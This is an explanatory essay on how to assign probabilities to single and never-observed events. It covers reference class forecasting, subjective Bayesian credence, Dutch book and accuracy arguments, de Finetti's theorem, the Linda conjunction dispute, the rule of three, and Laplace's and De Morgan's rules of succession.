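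### The outside view

Kyburg thinks people make too much of the difference between unique and repeatable events, because every event is unique and also belongs to kinds. No particular coin toss can happen twice. Someone who has known Kyburg's friend Sam for years has a fair idea of how often Sam goes to the movies on a weeknight, which helps in judging whether he will be at home tonight, even though that seems like a one-off question. Kyburg warns against treating the variety of things we know about Sam as an excuse for guessing wildly.

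The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw an expert overlook what he knew about similar projects. Kahneman was on a team developing a school curriculum in Israel, and everyone on it estimated how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams he had known. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. It finished eight years later. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) uses the story to contrast the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project, with the outside view, a forecast based on the results of similar projects.

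Reference class forecasting is a formal way to take the outside view. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends that planners of a new subway collect comparable past projects, find out how far each one's cost differed from its forecast, and decide where their own project belongs in that distribution. This gives a range of outcomes with probabilities. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) explains that the method doesn't involve predicting the particular events that will cause trouble.

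The first practical use of reference class forecasting was in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners had estimated the cost at £320 million, and the forecast raised this to £400 million, a budget with a 20% risk of overrun. British government guidance on project appraisal now requires planners to add allowances for optimism, and *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) traces those allowances to forecasts of this kind.

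One argument for the outside view is that ordinary forecasts have done badly. *Policy and Planning* reports an average cost overrun of about 45% for rail projects. If planners' errors were unbiased, overruns and savings would roughly cancel out. The average overrun is strong evidence that planners' forecasts are too low, although some of the shortfall may come from planners who deliberately understate costs to win approval. It is weaker evidence for the claim, also made in this literature, that the outside view is usually more accurate than ordinary forecasting when people apply both with equal skill. To test that claim, we would need to compare both kinds of forecast for the same projects.

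The outside view also doesn't avoid the reference class problem. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as "both art and science". In the final step of the Edinburgh report, planners judge whether the project is more or less risky than its class, so the estimate still depends partly on their own judgment. But a cost estimate is easier to check when the planner has to name the class and justify any departure from its average.

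### When there is no close class

Planners often insist that their project has no precedent. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this uniqueness bias and says it is a fallacy that leads people to underestimate risk. The fallacy applies to a city's first subway, which is new to the city but uses technology that is familiar elsewhere. *Policy and Planning* says the outside view is likely to be especially useful for such projects, but that the right class of past projects is harder to find when the technology is new.

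Even a loose class can be useful, because its record includes surprises. The final cost of a finished project reflects every problem, foreseen or not. Likewise, Cross and Vesely's failure rate of about one in ten includes failures from causes that the engineers hadn't thought of. Neutron's engineers therefore shouldn't put the chance of failure far below 10% merely because they can't think of what would go wrong. They might have better reasons to go lower, such as unusually thorough testing. How much lower depends on how background knowledge should affect the estimate.

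Forecasters have far fewer comparable cases for a catastrophe caused by a technology that nobody has yet invented. *Delusion and Deception* acknowledges that forecasts based on precedent may miss extreme outcomes outside all precedents. A forecaster could count all past inventions, very few of which have caused a catastrophe, or only those with the power to kill millions of people. The second class is more relevant, but it has too few members for the frequency of catastrophes within it to be a good guide to the next one.

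## What does a subjective Bayesian mean by the probability of a single event?

For a subjective Bayesian, the probability of a single event is a person's credence, or degree of belief, that it will happen. One forecaster may give the Neutron rocket's first flight a 10% probability of failure, while a colleague who has read the same records may give it 20%. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, says that we should therefore speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, and never of *the* probability. We still need to know what makes a belief a 10% belief rather than a 20% one.

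Frank Ramsey held that the strength of a belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. He thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since even a walk to the station is a bet that the train will run. He rejected measuring beliefs by how strongly people feel them, because nobody feels strongly about things they take for granted. Gillies, for example, is sure when he cuts a slice of bread that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he has no particular feeling about it.

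### A price for a bet

Bruno de Finetti defined credence in terms of betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Neutron's first flight fails and nothing if it doesn't. Your credence in failure is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 10 cents, your credence is 10%.

In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks Mr B to name his price and only then decides whether Mr B will buy or sell. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know, he does best to name the price he believes in. De Finetti used to have his students set betting rates for Italian football games. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

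The definition assumes that everyone has exactly one such price. But a person might pay 5 cents for the ticket and want 20 cents before selling it, or refuse to trade at all. A person's need for money can also distort the measurement. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes someone who needs a dollar for the bus home and will gamble at terrible odds for a chance of getting it. Those odds mostly reflect how much the person wants to get home. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had noticed that people don't bother about trivial sums. Gillies thinks a psychologist can usually find a stake that is neither too large nor too small.

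A bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a large bet that you will sleep well tonight may keep you awake. Sometimes the prize would be worthless if the bet paid out. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Worthless prizes are a serious difficulty for measuring probabilities of catastrophe. Someone could think it quite likely that a new technology will destroy civilisation and still pay nothing for a bet on it, because there would be nobody to pay out and nothing to spend the money on.

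One repair is to define credence as the price the person regards as fair to both sides of a bet, without requiring them to place it. They then have no bet to lose sleep over, but a dollar can still be worth more to one person than to another.

### From preferences to credences

Ramsey avoided relying on money by starting from preferences among outcomes of any kind. For example, Ann might prefer a holiday in Japan to staying at home, and not care how a certain coin lands. One gamble gives her Japan on heads and home on tails, and another does the reverse. If she is indifferent between the gambles, her credence in heads must be 1/2, because otherwise she would prefer the one that gives her Japan on the side she thinks more likely.

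We can then use the coin to assign each option a number, called its utility for Ann. We can give Japan 100 and home 0, though any two numbers will do if Japan's is higher. If Ann likes a week in Wales exactly as much as the coin gamble between Japan and home, Wales has a utility of 50. If she likes a day at the seaside as much as a coin gamble between Wales and home, the seaside has a utility of 25.

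Finally, we ask about the rocket. Suppose Ann is indifferent between the day at the seaside for certain and a gamble that gives her Japan if Neutron fails and home if it doesn't. Her credence in failure is then:

(25 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.25

In general, if a person is indifferent between a middling outcome *m* and a gamble that yields the better outcome *b* if E happens and the worse outcome *w* otherwise, then P(E) = [u(*m*) − u(*w*)] / [u(*b*) − u(*w*)], where u is utility. The outcomes have to include everything Ann cares about. If she works for Rocket Lab, Japan after a failed launch is a different outcome from Japan after a successful one.

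The American statistician Leonard Savage used preferences to compare probabilities directly. If Ann would rather stake a prize on Neutron failing than on drawing a spade from a shuffled pack, she thinks failure is more likely. With enough such comparisons, we can narrow her credence down to a number. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. He also proved that only one set of probabilities fits those choices.

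Real people often don't choose like that. Neth (2023) discusses a well-known case in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*. Some people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the second preference means that 0.10 × u($5m) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m). Adding 0.89 × u($1m) to both sides shows that the lottery has a higher expected utility than the certain million, which contradicts the first preference.

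These people still seem to have views about how likely things are, but Ramsey's method can't measure them. It also fails for someone who can't rank a career as a doctor against one as a rock star. Neth proves that Savage's comparisons yield a unique set of probabilities under much weaker assumptions about rationality.

It is less clear whether any theorem of this kind describes the degrees of belief a person actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that we could also represent the same preferences with credences that break the probability rules, so we would need a reason to favour the representation that obeys them. Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, and instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

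### The sure loss

One reason a person's betting prices should obey the probability rules is that prices that break them can guarantee a loss. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.3 that the flight will fail and 0.6 that it will succeed. He is willing to sell a ticket that pays 1 on failure for 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 on success for 0.6. If he sells both, he collects 0.9 but must pay out 1 whether the flight fails or succeeds, so he loses 0.1. If his credences were 0.5 and 0.6, an opponent could sell him both tickets for 1.1 and pay back only 1.

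A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti called credences coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Dutch book theorem is that credences that break the probability rules are incoherent.

The rule for conditional probability has a similar defence, which uses a bet that both sides call off if some condition isn't met. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.8 that Neutron's stages will separate, and 0.9 that it will reach orbit if they do. Since it can't reach orbit without separating, her credence in orbit should be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Instead it is 0.75. An opponent can sell her an orbit ticket and buy two other bets from her, with these results for her:

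| What happens | Orbit ticket, bought for 0.75 | Bet on orbit if the stages separate, sold for 0.90 | 0.9 of a separation ticket, sold for 0.72 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separation | −0.75 | 0 (called off) | +0.72 | −0.03 |
| Separation but no orbit | −0.75 | +0.90 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Orbit | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.03 |

The argument also needs the converse theorem, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person who obeys the rules. Without it, obeying them might not protect anyone. Hájek compares the argument without the converse to a warning that people who break a rule will eventually die, which is true but also applies to people who keep it. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse independently in 1955. It holds because every bet at a coherent person's prices has an expected gain of zero by that person's own probabilities, and an average of zero can't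 come entirely from losses.

An obvious objection is that the man with credences of 0.3 and 0.6 can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone who wants to exploit him. He might even profit by buying the two tickets instead of selling them, since he would pay 0.9 and be sure to receive 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech Book". If a possible sure loss were enough reason to reject incoherent credences, a possible sure gain ought to be a reason to have them.

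Even if incoherence did cost money, this might only make it imprudent. David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture people for breaking the probability rules. People would then have a good practical reason to obey the rules, but the threat of torture would not show what is wrong with beliefs that break them.

Ramsey's remarks suggest a better reading. He wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the form in which someone offered the options, "which would be absurd". Together, the failure ticket and the success ticket are worth 1, because one of them must pay. The man's valuations are inconsistent even if he never bets, because he values the pair at 0.9 if he considers the tickets one at a time and at 1 if he notices that one of them must pay.

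This reading still assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Hájek's bus passenger is a counterexample if the prizes are in money, since two prizes of half the fare may be nearly worthless separately but very useful together. Coherence also sets a standard that no human could fully meet, because it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. A mathematician who is 70% sure of an unproved theorem that happens to be true is incoherent, although 70% may be a sensible response to the evidence.

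### Accuracy

De Finetti eventually decided that betting belongs to the theory of games, and turned to rules for scoring forecasts. The best known is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between a person's credences and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

If the flight fails, the man with credences of 0.3 in failure and 0.6 in success scores (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.85. If it succeeds, he scores 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Compare him with someone whose credences are 0.35 and 0.65:

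| | Credences 0.3 and 0.6 | Credences 0.35 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| The flight fails | 0.85 | 0.845 |
| The flight succeeds | 0.25 | 0.245 |

We can know before the launch that the second person will do better either way. On a graph of the two credences, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line where they sum to 1, and the ends of that line are the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0.3, 0.6) is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.35, 0.65), brings it closer to both ends. A point already on the line can only get closer to one end by moving away from the other, so no alternative is closer to the truth than a coherent pair in both cases.

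In 1998, the American philosopher James Joyce extended an earlier theorem of de Finetti's to a family of accuracy measures. His argument doesn't involve money or opponents, so it gives us a reason to be coherent based on the accuracy of our beliefs.

But it does depend on how we measure accuracy. If we add up the plain errors instead of their squares, both people score 1.3 if the flight fails and 0.7 if it succeeds, so the incoherent pair is no worse. Defenders of the accuracy argument can reply that plain errors are a bad measure because they reward exaggeration. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 would expect to score best by announcing 1, whereas with the Brier score she would expect to score best by announcing 0.6. This is a good reason to prefer squared errors, but it means the accuracy argument depends on an additional premise about how to measure accuracy.

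The argument also doesn't show which credence the man should change. He may have excellent evidence for his 0.3 and have been careless about his 0.6. The natural correction is then to 0.3 and 0.7, but this pair doesn't beat his original one in both cases, because it scores worse if the flight fails (0.98 against 0.85).

### What coherence leaves open

Both arguments are about combinations of credences. The man's credences of 0.3 and 0.6 are each acceptable alone but incoherent together. Someone with credences of 0.1 in failure and 0.9 in success is coherent, and so is someone with the reverse, so no Dutch book can show which of them is right about Neutron.

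Coherence links the probability of a single event to the probabilities of other events. Someone who gives a flight an 8% chance of ending in engine failure can't consistently give it a 5% chance of failing overall. Such links help people find mistakes in their thinking, but a person can always restore coherence by changing either number. In de Finetti's version of subjective Bayesianism, the only further requirement is to update on new evidence by the rule for conditional probability. Critics complain that these requirements permit any opinion at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person could meet them and still be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe.

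### How frequencies come to guide credence

A subjectivist still has to explain why we should pay attention to records such as Cross and Vesely's 15 failures in 151 flights. De Finetti held that probability does not exist outside people's minds, so he couldn't say that the flights give us information about an objective probability of failure. His answer was a theorem. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he described it in a 1974 preface as a bridge between the subjective approach and the older statistical one.

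The theorem is about exchangeable credences. A person's credences about a series of trials are exchangeable if they depend only on how many trials turn out each way, not on the order. For three flights, this means that "failure, success, success" and "success, success, failure" are equally probable.

Treating the order of trials as irrelevant is different from treating the trials as independent. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) illustrates the difference with marble draws. If we treated the draws as independent, a hundred red marbles in a row would not change our probability that the next one is red. But we would expect another red, even if we thought the order of the draws was irrelevant.

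Belief in an unknown frequency produces credences of this kind. Suppose an analyst thinks that a type of rocket fails either 10% or 50% of the time, and has a credence of 1/2 in each. Her credence that the first flight fails is the average, 0.3. Her credence in a failure followed by a success is half of 0.1 × 0.9 plus half of 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17, the same as for a success followed by a failure. Her credence in two failures is 0.13. So if the first flight fails, her credence that the second will fail rises from 0.3 to 0.13/0.3, or about 0.43. If ten of 100 flights fail, she will be almost certain that the rate is 10%, and her credence in a failure on the next flight will be very close to 0.1.

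De Finetti proved the converse. If someone's credences about a series are exchangeable, and would remain so however long the series became, then they are the same as those of a person who believes in an unknown frequency θ, spreads credence over its possible values, and treats the trials as independent given θ. This holds even if the first person doesn't believe that θ exists. In symbols, the credence in any particular sequence with *f* failures and *s* successes is the average of θ^*f* × (1 − θ)^*s* over the possible values of θ, with weights that the person's own credences determine.

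*De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) sketches a proof that treats the flights as the start of a much longer series. If we knew the total number of failures in that series, exchangeability would make every order equally probable, as when we draw balls from an urn without replacement. Draws with replacement are independent, and when the urn is very large, replacing the balls makes hardly any difference, so the flights would be almost independent.

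Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds only approximately for a short series that can't be extended. If we draw both balls from an urn containing one red and one black, the two possible orders are equally probable. But after drawing the red ball, we are certain the next will be black. We could not have that certainty if the draws were independent with an unknown frequency.

The theorem explains how Cross and Vesely's record could guide a credence about Neutron. If someone regards Neutron's first flight and those 151 flights as exchangeable, and didn't start out nearly certain of some other failure rate, she will end up with a credence of about 10% that it will fail. Someone who thinks Neutron differs from the others in an important way is free to reach a different credence. Deciding which cases to treat as exchangeable is the subjectivist's version of choosing a reference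 class, and it depends just as much on judgment. If engineers fix faults between flights, early flights are more likely to fail than later ones, so the order matters. De Finetti allowed for this with a weaker condition, in which order is irrelevant only within each group, such as first flights or later flights.

Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that rational credences should have this symmetry. It seems too restrictive in some cases. If a coin alternated between heads and tails for a hundred tosses, most people would start to expect the pattern to continue, but a person with exchangeable credences would base their prediction only on the fact that there were fifty of each.

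Schwarz also considers two scientists whose credences have such different symmetries that, after seeing the same data, one puts the half-life of radium-227 at 42 seconds and the other at 42 years. A strict follower of de Finetti can't say that the second scientist is wrong about an objective chance. Schwarz suggests ruling out such starting points as irrational, which would move the theory towards objective Bayesianism.

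### The dispute over Linda

Coherence is a standard for credences rather than a description of them, because people often break the probability rules. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some psychologists deny that coherence is the right standard for single events.

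The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that this wasn't a violation of probability theory. For a frequentist like von Mises, Linda is a single case and the rules don't apply to her. Gigerenzer cited an experiment, published in 1988, in which Klaus Fiedler asked the question in terms of frequencies. Fiedler told people that 100 persons fitted Linda's description, and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. 22% gave the higher number to the feminist bank tellers, compared with 91% who made the corresponding mistake about Linda herself.

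Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1983. They asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of answers, but in only 25% when people were asked how many out of 100 men.

*On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), a reply to Gigerenzer, argues that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not we can put a number on that person's survival, and that most people would regard this as true rather than meaningless. The paper also reports putting the frequency question to separate groups, one estimating only the number of bank tellers and the other only the number of feminist bank tellers. The estimates for feminist bank tellers were higher. This suggests that frequencies help mainly by making it easier to see that one group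 lies inside the other, which people can see only if they are asked about both.

In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, published joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. Phrasing the question in terms of frequencies did not eliminate the error by itself. The error disappeared when they also used Hertwig's clearer wording and removed unrelated items from the list. Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted these results differently.

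Gigerenzer's appeal to the frequency theory is least convincing for another version of the problem in the 1983 paper, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement about Linda they would rather bet on for a prize of $10. Most (56%) chose the feminist bank teller. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, and it also wins if Linda is a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so it is the better bet even if a single case has no probability.

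## What follows from the fact that the event has never happened?

An event that has never happened has an observed frequency of 0, but this doesn't make it impossible. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) describes a hospital that starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds, without heart monitors. Over six months it admits 100 of these patients, and none has a cardiac arrest. Anyone who thinks the probability for the next patient is 0 should be willing to bet everything they own, to win a penny, that the patient won't have a cardiac arrest. Nobody should make that bet, so the hospital needs a probability above 0.

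### The rule of three

One approach is to ask how high the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each patient independently has a probability *p* of cardiac arrest, the probability that *n* patients in a row have none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a risk of 1%, 100 patients would all escape about 37% of the time. With a risk of 3%, they would do so only about 5% of the time. To find the risk at which the figure is exactly 5%, we solve:

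(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. For 100 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. It advised using the rule for more than 30 cases. By this standard, a surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not a rate of 4%.

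The rule's 95% is a confidence level in Neyman's sense, not the probability that this hospital's risk is below 3%. The 3% is an upper limit rather than the best estimate of the risk, which is probably much lower. In simulations by Decision Science News with true defect rates of 1 to 3 in 1,000, almost all the upper limits were above the true rate when testing stopped halfway to the first defect.

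Another mistake is to conclude that the next 100 patients will have at most three cardiac arrests. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that three is a limit on the average number of events in such a series, and the actual number can be higher by chance. They find that we can be only about 87.5% to 93.75% confident of "at most three", and suggest a limit of four.

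Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate, which approximates the value that minimises the largest expected error. For the 100 patients, this is 0.4%. They also apply it to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, compared with a national rate of 1%, and they take this to suggest that the change reduced the risk. This is weak evidence, because a hospital with the national rate would still have no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time.

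In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable classical answer for counts of zero and turned to Bayesian methods. Bayesian methods give a probability for the next case, but they require a prior.

### Laplace's rule and imaginary trials

Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally probable. We can picture this by marking a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and letting *p* be its distance from the left-hand end. For each trial, we mark another random point, and the event happens if that point lands to the left of the first.

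After 100 trials without the event, all 100 points are to the right of the mark. The event will happen on the next trial only if the new point lands to the left of everything already on the line. There will then be 102 points, counting the mark, and each is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the probability is 1/102. In general, after *s* occurrences in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of the event on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

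Laplace's rule of succession amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one with the event and one without. For a rocket with eight flights and no failures, this gives one failure in ten trials, which matches the FAA's Bayesian estimate of 1/10.

Beta distributions allow other imaginary records. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). Observing *s* occurrences in *n* trials multiplies that weight by *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*). The probability of the event on the next trial is the average of this distribution, (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The prior therefore works like an earlier record of *a* + *b* trials in which the event happened *a* times.

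Here are the results of three priors for the same 100 clean trials:

| Prior | Imaginary earlier record | Probability on the next trial | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 occurrence in 2 trials | 1/102, or 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 occurrences in 1 trial | 0.5/101, or 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 occurrence in 1,000 trials | 1/1,100, or 0.09% | 0.27% |

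The highest probability is more than ten times the lowest. The first two differ by a factor of two, even though statisticians use both as defaults when they want the prior to add as little information as possible. Kerman (2011) reports in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that there is no consensus on which default to use, and proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3), which would give 0.33% here. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common defaults that agree with the rule of three.

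The value of *a* also determines how much a first occurrence would change the estimate. *First time seeing a rare event* gives the example of someone who has looked at thousands of dogs and then sees one with two tails. If the event happened on the 101st trial, the estimate would roughly double under the uniform prior, from 1/102 to 2/103, and roughly triple under the Jeffreys prior, from 0.5/101 to 1.5/102.

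### Conservative or candid?

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback argued that we should choose a prior that reflects what we know. The usual default priors are symmetrical, so they give a probability of one-half to values of *p* above 0.5. If *p* is the chance that a new drug harms a patient, these priors imply that the drug is as likely as not to harm more than half the people who take it, which no doctor believes.

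Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that, before seeing the data, we expect the new agent to have the old agent's risk of 0.15% and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgments. Updating this prior on the 167 patients gives a 0.022% probability that the next patient has a serious reaction.

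That is about a seventh of the old risk, a surprisingly large drop. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be about a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. The estimate falls so far because *a* is tiny, so the prior assigns a probability of more than 50% to the risk being below one in a hundred million. Few doctors would agree with that, even if they accepted the two judgments behind the prior. If the next patient had a reaction, the estimate would rise about 25-fold. Kerman notes that Tuyl and colleagues have criticised priors with a parameter below 1, especially those close to 0, for influencing the result too much.

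The case for informative priors is stronger in their other example, about Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affects one baby in 250,000, and the test detects nearly every case. The probability that she had it therefore depended on the test's false positive rate, and the test had no known false positives.

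In a million babies, the test would correctly identify about four with the disorder. At the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, 3/13,000, it would also wrongly flag about 231 healthy babies, so Casey's probability of having the disorder would be under 2%. At the observed rate of 0, she would certainly have it. Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior based on what they knew about the test and the advice of medical experts. With that prior, the estimated false-positive rate is 1/14,000, or about 71 babies in a million, and the probability that Casey had the disorder is 5.3%.

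Analysts often choose the upper limit to be conservative. But overstating the false-positive rate makes a sick baby look healthy, which is the more dangerous mistake. Winkler and colleagues instead recommend using all the available information and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

The choice of prior made little difference to Casey's result, because 13,000 real tests outweighed 1,000 imaginary ones. A uniform prior would have given 4.9%. With only 100 real cases, the 1,000 imaginary cases in a Beta(1, 999) prior outnumber the real ones ten to one, and the reliability of the estimate depends mostly on whether the analyst had good reasons for choosing that prior.

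### How long is one trial?

To apply Laplace's rule, we need a number of trials. We can count patients or rocket launches, but a war or an earthquake can begin at any time, so we have to divide time into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the resulting probability depends on how we divide it.

After *n* clear trials, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next is clear too. If it is, the probability for the one after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, and the probability of *m* more clear trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event in the coming year is therefore:

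| Record so far | If a trial is a year | If a trial is a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 365/366 |
| Two clear years | 1/4 | 365/1,096, or about 1/3 |
| 100 clear years | 1/102 | about 1/101 |

The two columns use different priors for the same event. A uniform prior for the daily chance gives a probability of one-half to daily chances above 50%, any of which would make a year without the event practically impossible. A uniform prior for the annual chance makes a year without the event as likely as not. The difference becomes unimportant given a long record, which a new kind of event doesn't have.

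Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to divide time ever more finely. If the record covers a clear period *T*, the probability of no event in a further period *t* approaches:

1 / (1 + *t*/*T*) = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

After two years without the event, the formula gives a 1/3 chance of at least one event in the coming year, whatever unit of time we use. But after only one day without the event it gives 365/366, and with no record at all it gives a probability of 1. Its authors warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

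We also have to choose when the record begins. Suppose two states have never fought in the 80 years since both became independent, and one of them acquired nuclear weapons ten years ago. The chance of war in the next decade is 10/90, or 11%, if we start at independence, and 10/20, or 50%, if we start when the weapons were acquired. This is the reference class problem again, with periods of history as the classes.

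When there is information about similar events, Sevilla and Erdil recommend a more careful approach that Tom Davidson developed for forecasting advances in AI. Davidson sets the first-year probability from reference classes, then updates it for each year that passes without the event. For example, if comparable events suggest a first-year probability of 1/300, a Beta(1, 299) prior gives a probability of 1/350 for the next year after 50 years without the event.

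### Will the sun rise tomorrow?

In 1814, Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history, which gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He immediately added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

A serious objection to the rule of succession is that it treats each sunrise as a separate trial with the same unknown chance of success. Sunrises all result from the Earth's rotation, so if a collision stopped the rotation, every later sunrise would fail too. To estimate the probability of such a collision, we would study the objects that might hit the Earth, and the number of past mornings would hardly matter.

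The rule does even worse at predicting whether a person will wake up tomorrow. A 20-year-old man has woken on about 7,300 mornings, so the rule gives him a chance of about 1 in 7,300 of not waking on the next. A 100-year-old woman has woken on about 36,500, so the rule gives her a fifth of his risk. But according to US mortality tables, her daily risk of death is about 300 times his.

Laplace's rule is correct for a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every possible bias is equally common. Without such facts, a uniform prior is a strong assumption rather than an expression of ignorance. For the sunrise, it means starting out 99% sure that the sun fails to rise on more than one morning in a hundred. A subjective Bayesian can agree that this describes nobody's beliefs and choose another prior. Some critics go further and say that when we know nothing about how an event comes about, the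 evidence doesn't justify assigning it any probability.

### Kinds that nobody has thought of

All these methods require us to name the event in advance. But a naturalist exploring a new region may come across a giant panda without ever having imagined such an animal. Laplace had a version of his rule for several possible outcomes, in which an outcome seen *n*ⱼ times in *N* observations has a probability of (*n*ⱼ + 1)/(*N* + *t*), where *t* is the number of possible kinds. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more category, for kinds not yet known to exist:

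- a known kind has a probability of (*n*ⱼ + 1)/(*N* + *t* + 1)
- a new kind has a probability of 1/(*N* + *t* + 1)

Suppose engineers know of 12 causes of launch failure and then investigate 100 failures. The probability that the next failure has an entirely new cause is 1/113.

De Morgan didn't make clear why this was the right rule. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, first shows that it is at least consistent, using an urn that contains one black ball and one ball of a different colour for each known kind. When we draw a coloured ball, we put it back with another of the same colour. If we draw the black ball, we put it back with a ball of a new colour. After *N* draws the urn contains *N* + *t* + 1 balls, only one of them black, which gives exactly De Morgan's probabilities.

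Zabell justifies this by arguing that the naturalist can have beliefs about patterns, such as the first and third animals being of the same kind and the second being different, without having beliefs about particular kinds such as pandas. If the probability of a pattern depends only on how many kinds have appeared once, how many twice, and so on, a theorem of John Kingman's plays the role of de Finetti's theorem for exchangeable credences. A natural family of priors then gives a probability of θ/(*N* + θ) that the next animal after *N* animals is of a new kind. With θ = 1 and no kinds known in advance, this is De Morgan's rule.

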